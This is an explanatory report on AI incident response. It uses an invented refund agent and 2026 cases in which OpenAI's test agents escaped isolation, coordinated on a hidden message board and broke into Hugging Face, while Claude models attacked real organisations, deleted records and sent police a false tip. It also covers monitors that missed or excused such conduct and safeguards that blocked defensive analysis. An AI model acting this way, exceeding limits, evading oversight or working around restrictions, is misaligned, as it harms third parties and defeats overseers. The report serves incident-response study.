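# Incident response readiness for AI failures: how quickly failures are noticed, passed on and acted upon

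## How an AI failure becomes a handled incident

Incident response is the organised work of noticing that a computer system has gone wrong, stopping the harm, repairing the damage and telling the people affected. Security teams and the engineers who run large online services have long used it to handle intrusions, outages and software defects. AI systems also fail in other ways, and more so when they are agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database. A person still decides what to do with a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may act on its own wrong conclusion more than once before anyone reads its output.

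Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI customer-service agent to handle refunds. The agent may approve refunds of up to $100 and must pass larger ones to a human colleague. The money comes from the accounts of the site's independent sellers. One morning, after someone edits its instructions, the agent starts approving refunds well over $100 without passing them on. This is a failure, meaning behaviour of an AI system outside what its operator intended or authorised, even if every customer deserved the money.

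The failure leaves observable traces, called signals, such as a log entry for a $240 refund with no human approver, a jump in the average refund size, or a complaint from a seller. Any of these might have an innocent explanation, since a product recall also pushes refunds up. Microsoft allows for this in its playbook (written steps for one type of incident) for investigating its own AI products. According to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*, investigators should treat a positive "jailbreak detected" field, which suggests that a user tried to talk the model out of its restrictions, as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. A failure or suspected failure becomes an incident when the organisation's rules require a response team to handle it.

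### The chain of moments

An AI failure becomes a handled incident through seven events, each with its own clock time. Onset is when the failure begins, and the first signal is the first trace of it. Detection is when a person or a monitor flags a signal as a possible failure. A monitor is software, often itself a model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags suspect cases. Recognition is when a responder understands what the signal means and that it needs a response. Escalation passes the incident to someone with the authority to stop the activity, and containment stops the failure from continuing or spreading. Notification means telling affected outsiders, authorities or the public.

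The table follows the refund agent through one day. All the times and amounts are invented.

| Moment | Invented time | What happens | Since the previous moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Onset | 09:00 | The agent approves its first refund above $100 | – |
| First signal | 09:02 | The payment log shows the refund with no human approver | 2 minutes |
| Detection | 09:05 | A monitor flags unusually large refunds and alerts the engineer on call | 3 minutes |
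| Recognition | 13:05 | The engineer reads the agent's conversations and sees that it is ignoring the limit | 4 hours |
| Escalation | 13:20 | The engineer reaches the payments manager, who may switch off the refund tool | 15 minutes |
| Containment | 13:30 | The manager switches it off | 10 minutes |
| Notification | 17:30 | The company writes to the affected sellers | 4 hours |

The alert came quickly, but the engineer who acknowledged it at 09:07 assumed that returns from a weekend sale explained the numbers and went back to other work. The incident lasted 270 minutes from onset to containment, and 240 of those minutes fell between detection and recognition. If the agent approved one improper refund every three minutes, it had approved two by the time the alert arrived and 90 by the time the manager cut it off.

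Now suppose the monitor had taken until 09:30 but had sent a more useful alert that read "refund above $100 without human approval". The engineer might have understood it by 09:40, and with the same 25 minutes for escalation and containment, the incident would have ended at 10:05, after 22 improper refunds. In this example, an alert that comes 25 minutes later saves more than three hours because the engineer can see from it what is wrong.

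Each interval has its own causes. The wait for a first signal depends on what the company records, and the wait for detection depends on whether a person or monitor is checking those records. A responder recognises the failure only after connecting an odd number with what the agent is supposed to do. The company then has to find the person in charge, and then a switch that works. It cannot notify those affected until it knows who they are. Incidents do not always follow this order. An automatic block can contain a failure before anyone has recognised it, and when a seller's complaint is the first signal, the seller knows of the problem before the company does.

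### The usual averages, and what they leave out

Organisations usually summarise these intervals as averages over many incidents. Rootly, a vendor of incident-management software, measures mean time to detect from the start of impact to detection. Mean time to acknowledge runs from the alert to the moment someone confirms having seen it. Mean time to contain covers the whole period until the threat can do no further harm, and TechTarget's *10 important incident response metrics and how to use them* breaks it into the times to detect, to identify and to respond. In the invented example, the marketplace took five minutes to detect the failure, two minutes to acknowledge the alert and four and a half hours to contain the failure, a delay that the first two figures would not show.

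Acknowledgement is a poor measure of recognition. Rootly warns that on-call engineers can easily game it. If they are given a target, they will acknowledge alerts promptly whether or not they then deal with them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a measure closer to recognition, called "time to know". It runs from the alert until an analyst acknowledges it as a risk and begins an investigation, so the engineer's click at 09:07 would not have counted.

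It also matters when the clock starts. *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, an O'Reilly chapter by Martin Check, an engineering manager at Microsoft's Azure cloud service, describes how Azure adds time to detect, time to engage the right engineer and time to fix into a single "time to mitigate". Azure starts counting when customers could first see the impact, even if its own monitoring missed it. That works for an outage, which customers see at once. The marketplace's sellers might notice nothing until they read a monthly statement, and starting the clock then would leave out most of the failure.

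There is also a statistical objection to the averages. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report published by Google, Davidovič used Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random trials on a computer) and statistical analysis to show that mean time to recovery and mean time to mitigation are poorly suited to making decisions or reading trends. De Vesine and Luck, of the software company Datadog, make a similar complaint about simple metrics for rare events such as incidents. If, for example, a company contains four incidents in half an hour each and a fifth in 50 hours, the mean is 10.4 hours, which is not close to any of the five, and next year's mean will depend mostly on whether there is another long incident. A company may have only a handful of agent incidents to count, so it seems more useful to record the time of every moment in each incident and look at where the longest ones stalled.

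### The standard response cycle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. The current third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced a 2012 version that described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and teams usually finished with them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new guide spreads the work over six continuous Functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which means setting policy and authority, understanding the risks, and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, from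 finding and analysing possible attacks to acting on them and restoring what they damaged. Teams use lessons from all six to make improvements as the lessons arise, rather than after the incident closes.

Most of the chain of moments fits inside Detect and Respond, but Nelson and colleagues use "escalation" for adding resources or time, and "elevation" for bringing in a higher level of management, which is closer to what escalation means here. Their definition of an incident is harder to apply. It covers occurrences that jeopardise, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, along with violations of law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. The refund agent may not qualify, because it leaked nothing, broke nothing and used an account that the company had given it. A security team could reasonably decide that the matter belonged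 to the finance department, and the finance department could just as reasonably treat it as a software problem. A company that wants its response team to handle such cases has to include them in its own incident criteria beforehand.

### What agents change

Much of established incident response practice also applies to AI failures. Microsoft's post *Incident response for AI: Same fire, different fuel* keeps these principles: one person clearly in command, containment before investigation, no penalty for raising a concern early, and plain communication about what the team knows and what it only suspects. The post then describes how AI systems differ from the software responders are used to, and agents increase nearly all of these differences.

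A silent failure is one in which the ordinary technical measures look normal. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how the company's engineers watch large services, recommends four basic measures: latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors and saturation (how full the system is). All four could look normal while the refund agent ignores its limit, because the payment system answers each request quickly and reports success. The chapter also covers responses that carry a success code but the wrong content, and notes that only end-to-end tests of the system will catch them. For an agent, such a test has to check whether it followed the company's rule about who may approve what.

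Microsoft lists other signals that could reveal silent failures: odd patterns in the output, a surge in user reports, unexpected behaviour after an update, and shifts in the confidence scores of classifiers (models that sort content into acceptable and harmful). Many organisations do not yet collect these signals and may first hear of an incident from customers or social media. According to the O'Reilly chapter, outages at Azure took ten times longer to detect when customers found them than when monitoring did. That figure comes from ordinary cloud services, so it is only a rough guide to agents.

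However, Google found that engineers who receive too many alerts start to skim or ignore them, including the real ones. The chapter advises against alerting a person merely because "something seems a bit weird", except in narrow security audits. That advice is sound for a web server but harder to follow for an agent, whose failure may seem only a bit weird until somebody reads the conversation.

AI failures are also hard to replay. With conventional software, responders can run the same input to reproduce a fault, then run it again after the repair to check that it worked. A model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow. Microsoft explains that the cause may lie in an interaction between training data, later fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's own words, and that an investigation may narrow the list of factors without isolating one defect. Suppose the refund agent exceeds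 its limit in 5% of suitable conversations. If a repair does nothing, an engineer who then tries 20 such conversations still has a 36% chance of seeing no violation (0.95^20). Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 clean trials, assuming the trials are independent and resemble real traffic. This is why Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guidance page for organisations, treats a period of monitoring after each repair as essential.

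If responders cannot recreate an event, they depend on the record of it. To protect privacy, however, AI systems often log little, keep logs only briefly and remove identities. Microsoft advises organisations to decide before an incident how much to keep, because the decision is no easier under time pressure.

The severity of an AI failure is also harder to judge from the event alone. Microsoft contrasts a model that gives inaccurate medical information with one that gets a trivia question wrong; the technical fault may be the same in both. For security incidents, Nelson and colleagues suggest weighing factors such as the importance of the affected system, the damage to data and the character of the attacker. But an agent's failure may have no attacker, and counting affected records is little help in judging a wrongly approved refund, which might be negligible for one seller and a month's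 rent for another. Microsoft therefore recommends also weighing the field of use, the people affected and the nature of the content, and adding AI-specific categories of harm so that a generic heading does not hide how serious a case is.

AI systems work so fast that every delay described so far can do more damage. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, similarly says in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* that an AI system may have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates. One of Microsoft's criteria for readiness is that a team can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the root cause. The criterion is sensible, but it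 leaves out any time lost before the declaration. The marketplace took 25 minutes to get from recognition to containment, so it would have met the criterion if it declared the incident at 13:05, even though four hours had already passed.

Finally, an agent can do harm entirely within its permissions. "There may be no attacker here," Porter told a Gartner conference in 2026; the system behaves as its owner authorised it to and still creates risk. He put the share of unauthorised AI transactions that will come from breaches of internal policy, such as oversharing of information or misguided AI behaviour, at 80% or more. This is an analyst's forecast and the article gives no data behind it, but the mechanism is plain enough. Conventional security monitoring looks at network traffic, logins, file changes and running programs, and the refund agent logs in with its own account and calls the tool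 it was built to call. (Agents do not always stay inside their permissions, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.)

Valid permissions also make containment harder. A company can disable a stolen account with little disruption, but disabling the refund agent also stops all the refunds it handles correctly and leaves customers waiting for a human. An engineer on call may not have the authority to accept that disruption, and in the invented example it took a quarter of an hour to find the manager who did.

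## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: four signals before the response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, 55 days after one of its teams saw an agent getting around its restrictions. The other three signals were a security alert on 27 June, an outage on 4 July and another security alert on 19 July. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates many events to the minute, so readers can work out where each signal stalled.

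The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards it applies to customers' models and relied on isolation instead. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet, but the agents could all install software from a shared package server. The trouble had begun earlier, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this server on 12 May asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board.

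### Late May: a team sees the message board

By 26 May agents had used the package server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run wrote to Hugging Face using access tokens that its users had left publicly exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting these writes with the July break-in, and does not say in its report whether the internal team saw them.

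OpenAI does not name the team or describe what it did next. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published alongside the report, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July were unaware of the message board and of what the communication between agents meant, although the team had made its observation 40 days earlier.

OpenAI's partial explanation is that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. The team may also have thought the behaviour was ordinary. Models often cheat in training, and when OpenAI later reviewed the relevant training runs, it found that most cheating consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history. An agent that goes online for a missing file looks much like that. This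 is a guess about the team's reasoning, but it would explain why nobody opened an incident.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes a stronger claim, that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI's own wording supports a slightly weaker claim, since a team can see forbidden access without knowing what made it possible. The difference matters because a security team would normally fix a known server flaw, whereas researchers might well see an oddly behaving agent as theirs to deal with.

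The delay may also have changed the model. The internal research model that later drove most of the break-in was trained while the message board and internet access were available. In one of the training runs that contributed to it, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the training reinforced this habit and probably made the model more likely to think of using a message board during the evaluation. If someone had stopped the training in May, the agents might have behaved differently in July.

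### 27 June: an alert, and advice to carry on

At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among the signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on".

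Detection worked reasonably well. The alert came the day after the takeover, and the responders identified the agents behind it. OpenAI has not published the reasons for the advice, but a hacking test provides an innocent explanation, as the weekend sale did for the engineer in the refund example, because agents told to find security flaws will scan things. That does not explain why agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages or moving through a network outside their sandboxes (the closed virtual computers in which they ran).

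The responders also seem to have missed the administrator-level takeover, the most serious part, since OpenAI describes finding it only on 5 July. In the meantime the agents kept their access, and by 29 June they could run their own code on the server. Two groups of staff had apparently now come across the message board, the first in May, but the leaders in charge of the response still did not know about it eight days after the responders found it.

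It is also unclear who made the decision. On-call staff "advised", but OpenAI does not identify anyone who accepted the advice. Since the incident, it has planned clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the rules in June were not fully clear.

### 4 to 7 July: an outage, a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the package server unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and while restoring the service, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. OpenAI's timeline entry for this is stamped 19:50 UTC. The responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that pointed to an administrator-level takeover. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours after the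 timeline entry. OpenAI also blocked the route to administrator control, removed a shared credential from new research work, restricted what agents could request from the server and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

The agents' misbehaviour received a full security response only after it caused an outage. The team's observation in May and the alert in June had not prompted one. The outage did because other people cannot do their jobs when a shared server stops working, and somebody is responsible for restoring it.

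By the usual measures, the responders repaired the server quickly and competently, but the leaders did not yet understand that the agents had been working together to get out. OpenAI acknowledges that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood". The rebuild happened to wipe the board, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone asked whether the agents would start another.

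Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the first of the agent runs they examined started at around 21:00 UTC that day. By 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours later, agents were on the internet again. They set up a new message board the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave.

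### Hugging Face notices first

OpenAI reports no alert between the 7 July restart and 19 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened entirely within that period. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Later that day the agents began running commands on one server, and under 13 hours after that they had administrative access across several clusters (groups of connected servers). By the end they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

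Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise, and several of those signals together pointed to a compromise. The disclosure dates the detection only to "earlier this week", after the intruder had spread through the company's clusters over a weekend. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company's later, more detailed account runs from a first hostile action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July to a last one about four and a half days later, at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.

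Four and a half days is not fast either, and the weekend may have contributed to the delay. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week". OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, although OpenAI does not mention staffing as a cause of delay.

Hugging Face moved quickly once it had recognised the intrusion. It used AI analysis agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions, which took hours rather than the days it would normally have expected. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one, so Hugging Face switched to an openly available model on its own machines. It replaced the stolen credentials, reported the incident to law enforcement and published its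 disclosure three days after the last hostile action.

This disclosure was also a signal for OpenAI. It described an autonomous system, apparently built on software for security research, that acted through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had restarted a large hacking evaluation on a package server that its own agents had just taken over. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there had yet asked whether the intruder might be one of its own models.

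### 19 and 20 July: the alert that led to a response

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts linked to the package server. The agents responsible had stopped attacking Hugging Face and turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the events that led to the break-in. OpenAI therefore found out about the Hugging Face attack partly by luck, because the agents would not have triggered this alert if they had stopped all activity after 13 July.

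Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. That response time would be respectable for many security teams, but in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, and took control of the machine running the package server.

Nobody had yet connected the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and said that it had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement the next day.

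Containment took longer. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by the end of 20 July, but it did not stop all training and use of the research model responsible until 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version of a model from the same family.

### Where the 55 days went

The 55 days from 26 May to 20 July divide into five periods, the last four of which cover the 23 days from 27 June.

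| Period | Days | What OpenAI had | What it lacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May to 27 June | 32 | A team's observation of the message board and forbidden internet access | Escalation |
| 27 June to 5 July | 8 | An alert, traced to its own agents | Recognition and escalation |
| 5 July to 7 July | 2 | A repaired server | Recognition of the behaviour behind the damage |
| 7 July to 19 July | 12 | No reported alert | Detection |
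| 19 July to 20 July | 1 | An alert, and staff stopping the runs | The link to Hugging Face |

On this count, OpenAI lost 42 days to recognition and escalation and 12 to detection, which supports the title of an analysis by the cybersecurity research firm IANS, *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). The split depends heavily on whether the observation in late May counts as detection. The team may have noticed the behaviour without flagging it to anybody, in which case the first 32 days also belong to detection, and the split reverses to 44 days for detection and 10 for recognition and escalation. OpenAI itself treats the episode as a weakness in how it escalated warnings. The record is firmer from 27 June, when a tool raised a formal alert, and over those 23 days the split is nearly even, with 10 days for recognition and escalation and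 12 for detection.

A count of days also doesn't show when the harm occurred. Everything that happened to Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July happened while OpenAI had seen no alert. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI had not noticed the days-long hack. The obvious description of that period is a failure of detection.

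The gap arose because OpenAI's monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident, as the company confirms. These monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, and already covered many of OpenAI's training runs for advanced models and most of its internal coding agents. The agents' reasoning in this incident was often explicit. One agent wrote that the group was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope", and carried on. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the estimate.

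An earlier alert could still have given OpenAI time to act before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face, at 04:38 on 11 July. On 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to stop the runs after an alert. At that pace, an alert by about 23:00 on 10 July would have led staff to start stopping the runs before the leak. That cutoff was nearly three full days after the agents regained internet access.

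That calculation assumes that staff would have acted on the alert as they did on 19 July, not as they did on 27 June. A reasoning monitor would have given the on-call staff more information, but in June they already knew that the agents were communicating and moving through the network, and they let the run continue. On balance, the incident looks like a failure of response that then produced a failure of detection. The leaders who restarted the evaluations on a server that agents had just taken over did not know about the message board, so they had less reason to insist on extra monitoring.

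Stopping the run on 27 June would not necessarily have protected Hugging Face, because the attack came from evaluations that OpenAI launched on 7 July. A responder who stopped the June run as a one-off nuisance would not have stopped the July launch. Someone had to recognise that the behaviour would return with the next batch of agents.

### How far hindsight excuses the delay

OpenAI assessed the response in a technical report and a post published on the same day. In the technical report, it states that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, it uses "should" instead of "could" and adds that weaknesses in responding to early warnings and escalating them contributed to the incident.

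The argument that the warning signs were clear only in hindsight is most convincing for late May. One agent passing notes on a package server did not look like the start of an attack on another company, and researchers see many strange things in training that lead nowhere. The argument is weaker for 27 June, when the responders already knew that the message board was connected to the movement through the network. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that its own agents had taken over one of its servers at administrator level, which was enough to show that the incident was serious.

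Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by IANS, focuses on this last point. He argues that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting the package server and still failed to add monitoring that would catch the next attempt, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". In OpenAI's defence, three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. The agents got out two days later through a flaw that neither the responders nor the manufacturer had known about, so it would be unfair to blame the responders for not patching it. But Williams is complaining about the lack of monitoring, which teams add because they expect to have missed something. The measures OpenAI lists for 5 and 6 July are repairs and restrictions, with no new monitoring of the server.

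Jessica Hebenstreit, another specialist quoted in the article, appreciated that OpenAI had published its findings but thought the details put the company "in a worse light". She also criticized the report for giving other defenders little they could use. The second criticism seems a little harsh, since few companies publish a minute-by-minute record of their own missed warnings. But the report has much less detail about what people did than about what the agents did. It gives the minute at which an agent created an administrator account, but not who received the observation in May or why the on-call staff advised against stopping the run in June.

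### What the outside inquiry could check

METR and Redwood Research ran the main independent inquiry into the incident. In it, Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. All of this passed through a server that OpenAI ran, so any monitor set up to look for traces of the activity could have found them.

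The inquiry also found that the attack had begun to weaken before anyone is known to have intervened. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably ended the runs, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, and might have faced a larger attack without the earlier stop.

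The inquiry, however, contains almost nothing about how OpenAI responded, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's investigation process, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned remedies. The investigators were to answer seven questions about the agents, such as which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid what they were doing. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out both the observation in May and the alert of 19 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

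The investigation was brief for an incident of this size. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They could not have read these unaided, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol had run about 5% of the agents that took part. They report that it made errors they did not catch for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They did not notice it lying but could not rule that out. They could not question the main model because it was not available to them.

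OpenAI could redact anything not already public. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. In a footnote to the version on METR's site, Wijk and colleagues add that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing judgements, but they stand by their conclusions.

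These limits matter less for the findings about the agents, which are based on a large body of records that the investigators could partly cross-check. But the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published and did not set out to confirm its claims. OpenAI has given the only detailed account of who at the company saw what and why the warnings went no further, and it is still reviewing that part.

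## Anthropic's evaluation breaches and a ledger of 59 agent incidents: failures found late

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a post of 30 July, reports that Claude models had reached the open internet during hacking tests and broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic had not noticed any of them.

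### Three break-ins

All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

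One exercise used a made-up company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a malware scanner at a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

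These runs left many signs that something was wrong. Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in its written reasoning in all four of its runs. PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. This contained part of the incident before anyone had recognised it, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company heard about the removal. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic later estimated that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a reviewer who was several hours behind could have interrupted one.

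Anthropic moved fast once it started looking. On 23 July, the first day of the review, it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its hacking evaluations. By the next day it had identified all three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations. It still had not reached one of them when it published on Thursday 30 July. Anthropic dates the oldest incident only to April, so it had gone unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days.

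Publishing within a week meant that Anthropic's first account needed correcting. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' own conduct, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September. Claude had often explained away good evidence that the internet was real, and the company said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. The September account also mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July post leaves out. An early notice with mistakes still seems more useful to an affected organisation than an accurate one six weeks later, as long as corrections follow.

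### How a look-back review works

A look-back review searches stored records for failures that nobody flagged when they happened, so a company that saves only final test scores cannot do one. For an agent, the review needs the full transcript of each run, including the commands, their outputs and the model's reasoning, and a record of which model ran in which environment. Network logs help to confirm where a connection went.

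Records also have to be kept long enough. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 90 days, a search that began on 23 July would have reached back only to 24 April. It might have missed the oldest of the three cases, and it would have missed a January break-in that came to light later.

The search starts from a known case, which shows reviewers what to look for. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic asked whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been cut off from it. Software can do part of this search, because a connection leaves traces such as web addresses. Reviewers have to choose which runs to search, narrow them down with a quick filter, read what remains and confirm the suspicious cases.

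Anthropic's first search missed an incident. The company searched 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. To disclose quickly, it relied on AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The set contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed since January. In hindsight, the search was weak because it started from the company's beliefs about which tests could reach the internet, and a wrong belief about this had led to the incidents.

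Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The four incidents involved only seven runs, but if Claude wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have 9,200 false alarms to check. A stricter standard for flagging transcripts would reduce that number but raise the risk of missing a real case.

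Checking that the search finds the known incidents is necessary, but the people who designed it already knew what those incidents looked like. In a harder test, someone else would hide invented cases of several kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search found.

A model that reviews another model's reasoning may accept its excuses. New monitors that Anthropic tested for reading transcripts after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research had similar trouble when the model helping them adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The wide search did catch the Mythos 5 case, but this weakness could hide an incident that nobody yet knows about.

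### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A look-back review finds variants of a known failure more easily than new kinds of failure, because both the filter and the reviewer's instructions describe the known one. Another of Anthropic's failures was of a new and quite different kind.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, where Claude submitted a tip suggesting it might know something about a case. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour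 on government sites and fake police tip*, Claude's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic would not have found this failure with the question it asked in July, because the agent was supposed to be on the web and did not break into anything. To see the failure, a reviewer had to consider who would receive the form and whether its contents were true.

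Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). That was nearly three weeks after it had published the results of the wide search. It is unclear whether that search covered these runs. The tip may have been less severe than what reviewers were looking for, or the 481 million transcripts may have left out a place where agents were dealing with the public.

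The tip was one of several milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report that Anthropic published on 9 October. AFP lists four categories: exploiting basic coding flaws, submitting forms on websites, getting round requirements for tokens or fees, and using short web links to avoid other limits. Anthropic groups most of them under "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. The next look-back review could therefore search for any case in which Claude worked around a restriction, although it would still miss failures that involved no restriction.

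| Anthropic failure | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Time unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest of the three break-ins disclosed in July | April | By 24 July | 85 to 114 days |
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January | August at the earliest | At least 182 days |
| False tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, and for the first 72 of those days it did not know. The other nine are harder to explain, given that in July it had begun notifying organisations within three days of identifying much more complicated incidents. (On 9 October the White House said that it now required AI companies to notify affected parties.)

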